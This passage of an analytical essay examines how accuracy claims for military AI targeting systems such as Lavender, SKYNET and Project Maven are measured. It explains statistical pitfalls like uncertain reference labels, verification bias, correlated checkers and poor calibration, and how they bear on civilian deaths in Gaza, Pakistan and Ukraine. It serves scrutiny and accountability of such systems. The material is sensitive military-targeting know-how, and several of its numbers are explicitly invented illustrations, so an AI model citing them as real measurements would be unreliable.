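B. defended the system even though he described its errors in detail. He said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and the machine "did it coldly".

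This is a serious argument, because nobody has shown that analysts working without the software did better than 90 per cent. Exhausted, grieving and under orders to find more targets, they might have been wrong one time in five. But the argument only supports using the software to choose between names. It does not justify officers no longer reading the files behind those names, since the army could have used the ranking and kept the review.

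A second officer accepted that point, but said that verifying the information is worth an intelligence officer's time only for a senior commander. For a junior militant, he said, the army accepts the margin of error and the risk of attacking someone by mistake. His reasoning assumes that the 10 per cent error rate is right for the people the army actually attacked. If the true rate was 24 per cent, as in the invented bands above, he was accepting more than twice as much error as he thought.

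Some evidence suggests that AI did outperform analysts on particular tasks. A sociologist interviewed Israeli reservists for research published in 2026, and one officer said he had run a live experiment comparing an AI system with intelligence officers. He said that in most cases the system was right more often, and that following the officers' judgement would have meant bombing more innocent people. Such an experiment needs a source of answers more reliable than both the system and the officers, and the account does not identify one. However, two people told The Washington Post that an audit had found a language-processing tool's predictions less accurate than a human officer's would have been.

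Other officers doubted how people were labelled more than how the percentage was calculated. The source from the training team objected to the loose definition of an operative, which would have affected every later percentage. The soldier who spoke to The Washington Post about facial recognition said the matches between photographs and Lavender's database seemed accurate, but some troops worried that nobody had confirmed that the people in the photographs were still active members.

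### If the system had made no mistakes

The sociologist argues that the debate about errors misses much of the harm. Israeli air strikes on planned targets go through legal review, so the air force needs a stated reason for each one. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts could produce about 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and produced 100 a day with it. Software that links each house or man to Hamas through a different set of data can supply thousands of individual reasons. Every strike may then look lawful to the people carrying it out, while the strikes together destroy whole neighbourhoods. On this view, an error-free system could have legitimised mass killing at least as effectively.

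An officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians, usually women and children. If the army identifies the operative correctly and the bomb kills everyone, 10 of the 11 dead, or 91 per cent, would be civilians, although Lavender's positive predictive value would be 100 per cent. Raising the system's accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent would spare the families of men marked by mistake, but it would not protect the families of real operatives. Their deaths followed from the decisions to strike junior operatives at home and to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each.

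It is harder to show that the army needed AI to do this. The government wanted very heavy bombing after 7 October, and commanders had already loosened the limits on civilian deaths. The army might have achieved a similar result with cruder lists, such as one of every house registered to a Hamas employee. The sociologist acknowledges these other causes and concedes that nobody knows whether pilots would have refused to bomb places that intelligence staff had not first turned into individual targets.

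## How wrong can an accuracy figure be when the reference labels are uncertain?

When staff check a sample of marked people and confirm 90 per cent of them as fighters, the true share of fighters depends on how often the staff reject real fighters and how often they confirm people who are not fighters. Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a blood test without a perfect way to tell who is ill. Medical statisticians have worked out how far such errors can shift a result, and most of their methods also apply to targeting.

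### Correcting for the checkers' mistakes

Let p be the true share of fighters among the people a system has marked. Let a be the chance that a checker confirms a real fighter, and b the chance that a checker wrongly confirms a non-fighter. The share of people the checkers confirm, q, combines their correct and mistaken confirmations:

q = ap + b(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − b) ÷ (a − b)

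Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The table applies it to checkers who confirm 90 per cent of a sample and recognise 98 per cent of real fighters. The last column adds the 95 per cent margin of error for a sample of 300 people.

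| Chance of confirming a non-fighter (b) | True share of fighters (p) | Range with 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 88–95% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 85–94% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 76–90% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 37–74% |

These values of b are illustrations, not estimates for Lavender or any other real system. When b is 0.18, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the reported 90 per cent is exactly right. The reported figure is slightly too low if b is smaller than that and too high if b is larger. If b were 0.9, a list with no fighters on it would still score 90 per cent.

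The ranges widen down the table because the correction divides the sampling error by a − b. A three-point margin becomes 19 points when b is 0.8. If the checkers confirm fighters and non-fighters equally often, a − b is zero, and their verdicts carry no information about who is on the list.

Because q is a weighted average of a and b, checkers who confirmed only 85 per cent of real fighters could have reached 90 per cent overall only by confirming an even higher share of non-fighters. Apart from sampling error, then, very strict checkers can't have produced a figure of 90 per cent. The true share of fighters could be as high as 100 per cent, but only if the checkers missed one fighter in ten.

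In medicine, a and b come from a separate study that compares the test with a better one. Edwards and colleagues give an example from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Other researchers had compared that kind of test with a laboratory method and found that the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated share infected to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of uninfected people in the comparison. To estimate b, a military would likewise need many people whom its system had marked and who were certainly not fighters.

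### Why b can be high

In the formula, b is the checker's error rate for non-fighters whom the system has marked, which may be far higher than the rate for civilians in general. A checker might wrongly confirm only 5 per cent of civilians picked at random. But the system marks civilians who look like fighters in the records, and a checker who reads the same records will wrongly confirm many of them.

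Suppose a misleading phone record put 70 of every 100 wrongly marked people on the list. The checkers see the same record and confirm all 70, plus six of the other 30, so b is 0.76. If they report that 90 per cent of the people on the list are fighters, the true share is about 64 per cent. For the same list, checkers who had their own evidence and wrongly confirmed only 20 per cent of non-fighters would have reported 70 per cent.

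Dentistry offers a close parallel. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, October 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference label was a person's reading of the same image the software had analysed. One commercial product detected 92.3 per cent of cases when researchers scored it against people's readings of the same X-rays. Software from the same product family detected 47.9 per cent in a different study, where the reference was specialists' readings of three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size and in patients, so the choice of reference may not account for the whole gap. When the checker and the software depend on the same evidence, they can make the same mistake. In dentistry that mistake is mostly a missed lesion, while in targeting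 the greater worry is a false alarm.

Even a moderate overlap between a test's errors and those of the reference can inflate the test's accuracy figure. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test detects 80 per cent of cases and the reference test detects only half. If the two tests tend to detect the same cases, with a correlation of 0.4, the first test appears to detect 96 per cent.

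Adding checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula treats n checkers whose errors have an average correlation r as equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models labelled 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten models at about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, two intelligence sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.3 independent sources, so a two-source rule protects people only to the extent that the sources are independent.

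Checkers may also defer to the system. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which 135 people said whether a picture they had just seen was marked as containing enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. If checkers who would have cleared 80 per cent of non-fighters changed their minds that often, b, the share of non-fighters they fail to clear, would rise from 0.2 to 0.67. That is probably too pessimistic, since participants changed their answer less often when it was "civilian", and the task did not imitate real military procedure.

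Training may reduce this deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 236 West Point cadets given a target identification task were less prone to over-rely on an algorithm than comparable members of the public. Hiding the system's output from the checkers should remove the deference, but Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that it does not prevent errors that come from shared evidence.

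### Cases that nobody can settle

Even checkers with good separate evidence will have too little of it to classify some people. If they cannot classify 30 per cent of a sample, and 90 per cent of the rest are fighters, the true share of fighters in the sample is between 63 and 93 per cent, depending on how many of the unclassified people are fighters.

A larger sample does not narrow that gap, because the gap equals the share of people left unsettled. The range also assumes that every settled verdict is right. If the checkers had the error rates in the third row of the table above, only 83 per cent of the settled people would be fighters, and the range would shift to between 58 and 88 per cent.

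A counting rule can hide this uncertainty. An office that presumes doubtful people to be civilians would report 63 per cent, one that counts them as enemies unless proved otherwise would report 93, and one that drops them from the sample would report 90. Dropping them is reasonable only if they resemble the people whose status the checkers could settle. Often they don't, because an active fighter tends to leave more traces in intelligence files than a man with no military role.

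*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a comparison of ways to handle unreadable heart scans when measuring accuracy. Counting each unreadable scan as a mistake gave a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The other approaches, including leaving those scans out, gave 0.96 to 0.99.

### Checking only marked or struck people

Doctors usually take a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above a certain level, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and it arises in targeting whenever staff check only the people a system has marked.

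The invented system described earlier marked 60 of 1,000 men, including 45 of the 50 fighters. If staff check only those 60, they can correctly report a positive predictive value of 75 per cent. But they will miss the five fighters the system didn't mark, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100 per cent instead of 90. They will also leave out the 935 non-fighters it correctly left unmarked, so its specificity will appear to be zero instead of 98.4 per cent.

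Checking a small sample of the unmarked men helps less than it seems to. If staff check a random 94 of the 940, there is about a 59 per cent chance that they find none of the five missed fighters, and sensitivity still appears to be 100 per cent. If they find one, they will multiply by ten, conclude that the system missed ten, and put sensitivity at 82 per cent. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes this problem, which is familiar in medicine.

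Checking only people whom the army has struck can distort positive predictive value too. Suppose 75 per cent of the men on a list are fighters. If the army strikes the 20 with the strongest intelligence against them, 19 might be fighters, and staff would report 95 per cent. If it strikes the 20 who are easiest to find at home, perhaps only ten are fighters, and staff would report 50 per cent. Staff can't tell from the struck men alone whether their figure is too high or too low.

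Evaluators sometimes determine the reference labels differently for people the system marked and people it didn't. For example, they search a marked man's file for evidence but assume that anyone unmarked is a civilian. According to Pavlou and colleagues, using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

### SKYNET and its seven couriers

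American analysts made a similar assumption about unmarked people in a test of SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers serving al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes the test. The program looked for phones whose movements and calls resembled those of known couriers, even if the phones had never been in contact. The analysts ran it on about 55 million phone identifiers, which is not a count of people because one person may use several.

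The analysts had seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers. They set each one aside in turn, trained the software to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones, and tested whether it could find the one set aside among random phones. They assumed none of the random phones belonged to a target. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, the software wrongly marked 0.18 per cent of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, which is a specificity of 99.992 per cent.

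There are so many phones that even small rates produce long lists. The slides do not give the number of couriers' phones, so the number in the table is invented.

| | False-alarm rate of 0.18% | False-alarm rate of 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 55 million phones | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Positive predictive value with 1,000 couriers' phones | 0.5% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value with 100 couriers' phones | 0.05% | 1.1% |

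If there were 1,000 couriers' phones, then at the lower false-alarm rate the software would find 500 of them and classify 99.99 per cent of all phones correctly, yet nine out of ten phones it marked would belong to people who were not couriers. This is because the base rate is so low. Even 1,000 couriers' phones would be only one in 55,000 of all phones.

The rates themselves are uncertain. The data scientist Patrick Ball criticised the reliance on so few known cases, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). With seven phones, software that found three would have a sensitivity anywhere from about 10 to 82 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The test used 100,000 random phones, so a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent means about eight false alarms. Another random 100,000 could plausibly have given four or 15, which would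 imply 2,200 or 8,250 false alarms across Pakistan. The assumption that none of the random phones belongs to a courier introduces less error. It counts any real courier among them as a false alarm, but if there were 1,000 couriers' phones in the country, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about two.

The analysts also checked the results on the full 55 million. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. This is good evidence that the software found phones of interest to the agency, but weaker evidence that it found couriers, because the NSA watches people for many reasons. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides do not establish who used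 the other 479 phones.

One of the highest-scoring phones probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan told The Intercept (2015) that he "absolutely" was not, and the NSA declined to explain the label. He was already on a terrorism watch list, so an evaluator using that list as the reference would have counted flagging him as a success. A journalist who meets militants will travel and make calls much as a courier does, and the same contacts may have put Zaidan on the watch list. If he was innocent, the software and the reference label were both wrong, perhaps for the same reason.

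The 99,000 is the number of phones the software would have marked wrongly at the threshold if the measured rate held across the country. Many readers took it as the number of people in danger of a drone strike, but nobody has established that SKYNET's results led to strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls it unlikely that officials chose targets from the software alone and more likely that they used such analysis as one source among several. The NSA called the results preliminary, and the slides focus on the top 100 and top 500 phones rather than on every phone above the threshold.

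### Working without true labels

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to use two imperfect tests to estimate each other's error rates, even if nobody knows who is ill. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because it treats each person's true status as a hidden class. Vets have used it to evaluate tests on cattle and foxes.

To see how it works, imagine that an army has software and a network of informants, and applies both to everyone in two districts. Each resident falls into one of four groups: marked by both, by the software only, by the informants only, or by neither. The four shares must add up to 100 per cent, so each district supplies three separate numbers, and two districts supply six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each method, and the base rate in each district. The share of people whom both methods mark, for instance, is

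Se₁ × Se₂ × π + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − π)

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each method and π is the district's base rate. With all six equations, the army can solve for the unknowns. With three methods, a single district is enough, according to the rule given in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions that the solution depends on. The base rates must differ between the populations, which is easy to satisfy if only one district is a stronghold of the armed group. Each method must also work equally well in both places. That is doubtful in a war, because informants may be plentiful in one district and absent from the other, and displaced people may share phones in only one.

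The third assumption is that the methods make their mistakes independently, so informants are no more likely to wrongly name a non-fighter the software has marked than one it hasn't. Suppose that, among 1,000 non-fighters, the software wrongly marks 10 per cent and the informants wrongly name 5 per cent. If the errors are independent, both methods will be wrong about the same five people, on average. But if intelligence officers ask informants about names the software has produced, the overlap could reach 50. The model allows for only about five shared errors, so it will tend to count most of the other 45 people as fighters and overestimate the accuracy of both methods.

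Independence can fail among real fighters too. Both methods can easily find a well-known commander, but both may miss a new recruit. Some latent-class models allow for this kind of dependence, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the analyst needs to know which tests are linked. That could be hard to trace in an intelligence service, where one report may feed several databases.

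The model finds the two hidden classes that best explain the pattern of marks, but these may not be fighters and civilians. If ties to Hamas influence both methods' marks, the class taken to be fighters may instead be "people with many ties to Hamas", including clerks and police officers.

### A sound audit

A military that wanted a trustworthy accuracy figure would have to write down which legal test defines a fighter, judge each person's status as of the day the system classified him, and fix the threshold, all before anyone saw a result. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the data tends to make a test look better than it is, especially in small studies.

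The auditors would then draw a random sample of marked people, before the army chose whom to strike, and another of people the system had not marked. Comparing known rocket commanders with known aid workers would be easier, but it would leave out the difficult cases. One review of 184 medical studies found that comparisons of this kind overestimated a test's performance threefold.

The checkers should not know whom the system marked, and they should use evidence from sources the system did not use. If the system works from phone data, they could rely on captured personnel records, interviews with prisoners and neighbours, or observation on the ground. To estimate a and b, the auditors could also mix in some people whose status a thorough investigation had already settled. Those people would need to resemble those the system marks, or the estimate of b would be too low.

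Every checker also needs to be able to answer "unknown". The invented results below are for a sample from a city where the system has marked 20,000 people and left 480,000 unmarked.

| Checkers' verdict | Marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 189 | 7 |
| Not a fighter | 21 | 553 |
| Unknown | 90 | 140 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

Even if every settled verdict is right, and ignoring sampling error, positive predictive value could be anywhere from 63 to 93 per cent. Sensitivity is far less certain. Between 1 and 21 per cent of the unmarked people are fighters, so the system missed between 4,800 and 100,800 fighters and found between 11 and 79 per cent of all the fighters in the city.

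Most of that uncertainty comes from the 140 unmarked people whose status is unknown, so the auditors would learn more by investigating some of them thoroughly than by adding hundreds of new names. If they picked 50 of the 140 at random, established everyone's status and found no fighters, the lower limit on sensitivity would rise from 11 per cent to just over 50 per cent.

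## What are accuracy figures for recognising objects measured against?

Software that looks for tanks is much easier to audit soundly than software that looks for combatants. A trained person can recognise a tank by its shape, and two people who disagree about a photograph can look at it again. Most of the percentages reported for Project Maven, which searches drone and satellite images, are for objects like tanks. They are usually measured against labels that people drew by hand, but the published accounts seldom specify who drew them or on which images.

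### Matching boxes

People called annotators draw a box around each object of interest in a set of images and name what is in it. Developers train the software on most of these images and keep the rest for testing. In the test, the software draws its own boxes on the images it has not seen, and testers compare them with the annotators' boxes.

Two boxes seldom coincide exactly, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. They usually divide the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. Suppose an annotator's box around a tank measures ten metres by four on the ground, and the software's box is the same size but shifted two metres along its length. The boxes share 32 square metres and together cover 48, so the ratio is 0.67. A rule that requires 0.5 counts the tank as found, while a rule that requires 0.75 counts the same box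 as both a false alarm and a missed tank.

Testers can then calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value, using the annotators' boxes in place of the real objects. Specificity is harder to calculate because nobody can count all the places in a photograph where there is no tank, but testers can count false alarms per square kilometre instead. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven, puts the rate at ten per square kilometre long after the system's deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, the software would raise 4,000 false alarms over an area 20 kilometres by 20. If the area held 50 tanks and the software found them all, only about one box in 80 would contain a tank.

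Civilian researchers publish much fuller results. The University of Maryland describes software that looks for artillery craters in the fields of eastern Ukraine, using satellite images from the start of the fighting in 2014. It found 55.9 per cent of the craters, and 42.7 per cent of its detections were correct. For every 1,000 craters, it found 559 and raised about 750 false alarms. It found 89.1 per cent of craters larger than 60 square metres, and 72.1 per cent of its detections in that size range were correct. The researchers also scored the software by the area of ground it classified correctly, which gave different percentages. In such work, people mark the reference craters on the images by hand, as in the examples in NASA Harvest's *Locating Unexploded Ordnance in Ukraine Using Satellite Imagery*.

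### What annotators can see

Maven's developers had trouble getting good labels. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) reports that thousands of people worked on them. Manson told The Wire China that the first annotators, volunteers from the armed services, were neither good enough nor consistent, and that some wrote expletives on the images out of frustration. Commercial firms then did the work with mixed success. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

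Annotators' mistakes can make software look worse than it is. If 100 tanks are present and the annotators label only 84, a perfect detector will draw 16 boxes that match no label, and its positive predictive value will appear to be 84 per cent. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that during an early American raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A test scored against those screeners' labels would have counted that detection as a false alarm. If the annotators and the software both miss a camouflaged tank, the score doesn't change.

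Decoys cause the opposite error. An annotator fooled by an inflatable tank will label it "tank", and software that gives the same label will be scored as correct. To catch the mistake, testers would need other evidence, such as a heat reading or a report from someone on the ground.

A different problem is that labelling a burnt-out tank "tank" is correct, but the label is a poor reason to fire at it. Manson says that in Ukraine, Maven's algorithms could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use the algorithms to assess damage.

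Civilians and fighters also drive the same pickup trucks. An annotator can correctly label an object as a truck without knowing whose it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. Helicopters then fired on it. A survivor says that he and his two friends, who died, were farm labourers. The US military rejected that claim, but the label "vehicle" was correct either way.

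Developers can photograph pedestrians and traffic lights from every angle, but they have few pictures of rare equipment such as Russian or Chinese missiles. They sometimes fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones. The labels on these images are exact because the developers put the missile there themselves. But a model that scores well on synthetic images may not score well on real ones.

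### Maven's percentages

The table gives the main success rates journalists have reported for Maven. The rates come from different tests, and some may not use the same definition of success.

| Setting | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Drone video, Middle East, December 2017, first days | about 60% |
| Same trial, just over a week later | about 80% |
| Afghanistan | 70% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
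| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% |
| Tanks, published in 2024 | about 60% |
| Snow, cloud or a new type of object, published in 2024 | as low as 30% |

The first two figures, from Defense One (2017), cover people, cars and types of building. The software was updated several times during the trial, so it may have improved at recognising objects on that stretch of ground rather than in general. In Somalia, where Maven also began operating in 2017, early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections there were wrong.

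Manson attributes the collapse in the Philippines to the background, which was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms failed on snow and on tanks. Detection scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images and the suppliers retrained their software, but this took time. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy can also fall below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, in which the software did best in the desert, unless the word "desert" covers very different conditions.

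The most quoted comparison is from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Bloomberg did not report how many images the test used, whether the soldiers and the software saw the same ones, how long the soldiers had, or how many false alarms either produced. If the figures are sensitivities (the share of actual tanks identified), software could raise its score by labelling every large vehicle a tank.

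It is also unclear what the soldiers' answers were scored against. To find that soldiers were right 84 per cent of the time, the testers must have had a more reliable source of answers than the soldiers. In a field exercise, they might have parked the tanks themselves, which would come close to ground truth. If they relied on a panel of senior analysts, the panel may have marked some correct answers wrong. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84 per cent may come from later work.

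Even the unit of counting can change the result. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson tells Hendrix (2026) that Maven's first algorithms judged each video frame separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered on and off. If a video shows one tank for 100 frames and the software detects it in 60, its sensitivity is 60 per cent when testers count frames but 100 per cent when they count tanks.

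People quickly drop such details when they repeat a figure. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the same 60 and 84 per cent but applies them to "objects" in general.

Software can be useful even if its success rate is lower than a soldier's. Maven's supporters told Manson that the comparison is unfair, because an algorithm can search far more territory than any person and leave the checking to analysts. Suppose every image contains one tank. Soldiers who examine 100 images will find 84 tanks, while software that examines 10,000 will find 6,000. How strong this argument is depends on whether the analysts have time to reject the false alarms.

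Speed tests have a similar gap. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking towards the target of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. But the team chose that clip because it knew a man was in it. To measure how often Maven reports people who aren't there, the team would also have needed clips of empty hillsides.

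All these figures are old. Maven Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in the first ten months of American support for Ukraine, and developers have had years to retrain the algorithms since then. It would be a mistake to assume that Maven is still right 60 per cent of the time, but there is no newer public figure to use instead. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", and the CSIS explainer gives gains in speed and staffing but no error rate. In 2026 Manson reported that Maven's algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She also said that accuracy at sea was "not where anyone would want it to be", partly because a splash on the lens of a drone boat could interrupt tracking.

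### Ninety per cent sure and 25 per cent right

An error rate is less dangerous if the software reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which the software did not do this, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report from the news site Defense One. An experimental program did well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence implied that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

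The program was badly calibrated, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right. An operator who trusted that confidence would have expected ten mistakes in 100 detections and got about 75. A stricter threshold would have helped only if correct detections had higher confidence than wrong ones.

Developers can correct the software's calibration without making it any better at finding missiles. If detections shown at 90 per cent confidence are right a quarter of the time, developers can change the displayed figure to 25 per cent. The operator would then know to distrust those detections, though three in four would still be wrong. But developers need labelled images from the new angle to work out the correction, and Simpson attributed the original problem to a shortage of suitable training images.

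Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration in particular conditions. Suppose software assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 detections, 900 over desert and 100 over snow. If 864 of the desert detections and 36 of the snow detections are right, the total is 900, which matches the 90 per cent confidence. But the software is right 96 per cent of the time over desert and 36 per cent of the time over snow.

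Simpson did not say how many images the Air Force used, what counted as a right answer or how high the first score was. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two tests, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused the failure. The program was experimental, and the test is five years old. The test is good evidence that a detector can fail without its confidence dropping, but it can't show how often current detectors do.

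Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the US military's usual readiness checks would miss failures like this one, because a program can pass a single field demonstration and still fail in fog or unfamiliar terrain. They want commanders to see false positive and false negative rates across many scenarios before deployment. Under that standard, a result like "60 per cent" would need to be reported with a list of the test conditions.

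### Ukraine's videos

Ukraine's army probably has better evidence of what its strikes hit than any other army at war. Drones film much of the front line, and most of the targets are vehicles or uniformed soldiers of a state's army. Units also have a reason to keep the footage, since they earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange the points for equipment. According to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), troops upload their videos to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, where specialists from Brave1, a government technology programme, verify them.

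Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. These totals include hits but not launches, so the increase does not show that drones became more accurate. October's hit rate would be 51 per cent if Ukraine launched 500,000 drones that month, but 26 per cent if it launched a million. Pilots have little reason to file video of a drone that loses its signal and falls in a field, because it earns them no points.

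A clear video can confirm that a drone struck a vehicle, and often what type of vehicle it was, but it may not confirm that the drone destroyed it. The attacking drone's camera stops on impact, so another drone usually has to film the result. The specialists also have to notice when two units claim the same burning truck.

The ministry says that the year's hits killed or seriously injured more than 320,000 Russian soldiers. Uniforms and positions near the front make "soldier" a much more reliable label here than "militant" is for a man in a Gaza apartment. Even so, film of a man falling may not show whether he died, was a medic or was trying to surrender. A man on a motorcycle in a village near the front may be a civilian. The specialists who decide these cases work for the same government as the pilots.

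The best-known claim about AI and accuracy in Ukraine concerns hit rates. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a CSIS estimate that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. It calls this a three- or fourfold improvement, although the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight times.

The improvement comes mainly from steering. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and the commentary site Trench Art explains that AI guidance lets the drone complete its attack anyway. A speaker at the CSIS event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* distinguishes this navigation from automatic target recognition, which helps the operator recognise an object and lock on to it. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, such systems typically don't find, select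 and attack targets on their own.

A hit rate therefore does not measure how often pilots identify targets correctly. Suppose pilots lock on to 100 objects, of which 80 are military vehicles and 20 are decoys or civilian cars. With a hit rate of 15 per cent, the drones hit 12 military vehicles and three of the other objects. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, they hit 60 military vehicles and 15 of the others. One hit in five is a mistake in both cases, but the number of mistakes rises from three to 15.

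The hit rate has limits even as a measure of guidance. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that these drones could not yet hit moving trucks, so a rate for parked vehicles may not apply to a moving convoy. If the most experienced units received the new drones first, part of the improvement may also be due to their pilots' skill.

### Testing for protected emblems

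Ukraine uses its strike footage to train AI, and allies want it for the same purpose. Ukrainian pilots attack mostly military targets, so the footage contains far fewer examples of vehicles that software must learn to leave alone. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that military training data in general consists largely of combat and lawful targets, and that the red cross, red crescent and red crystal appear to be missing from it or to count as background noise. The training sets are secret, so this is an inference.

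Aid workers are easy to confuse with soldiers in such data. They often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage. Many display their organisation's logo instead of one of the three emblems in the Geneva Conventions. According to Just Security, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do.

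If a test contains few ambulances, mistaking all of them for military trucks barely lowers a standard accuracy score. Suppose the test has 10,000 vehicles, including 20 ambulances with a red cross on the roof. The software classifies 9,500 vehicles correctly, which gives it a score of 95 per cent, but mistakes all 20 ambulances for military trucks. Correcting those 20 errors would raise the score only to 95.2 per cent, so a developer who wanted a better score would gain more by correcting the other 480.

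Just Security proposes a separate pass-or-fail test, in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that testers had validated the system for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area. Maven Smart System already draws blue boxes around schools, hospitals and friendly forces that its users must not hit. But if those boxes depend on a list of known sites, they will not protect an ambulance on the road.

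Such a test would have to be fairly large. If software passes 20 independent trials without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers would need about 300 trials without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. They would have to repeat the trials at different angles, in dust and at night, when a heat-detecting camera may not show a painted cross at all.

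The reference labels would be unusually reliable, because the testers could paint the emblem on a vehicle themselves. But they would show only whether the emblem was there. Fighters sometimes misuse ambulances, and most civilians have no emblem to display, so software could pass every trial and still mark a family's car as a target.

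## Can Gaza's death records test the accuracy claims?

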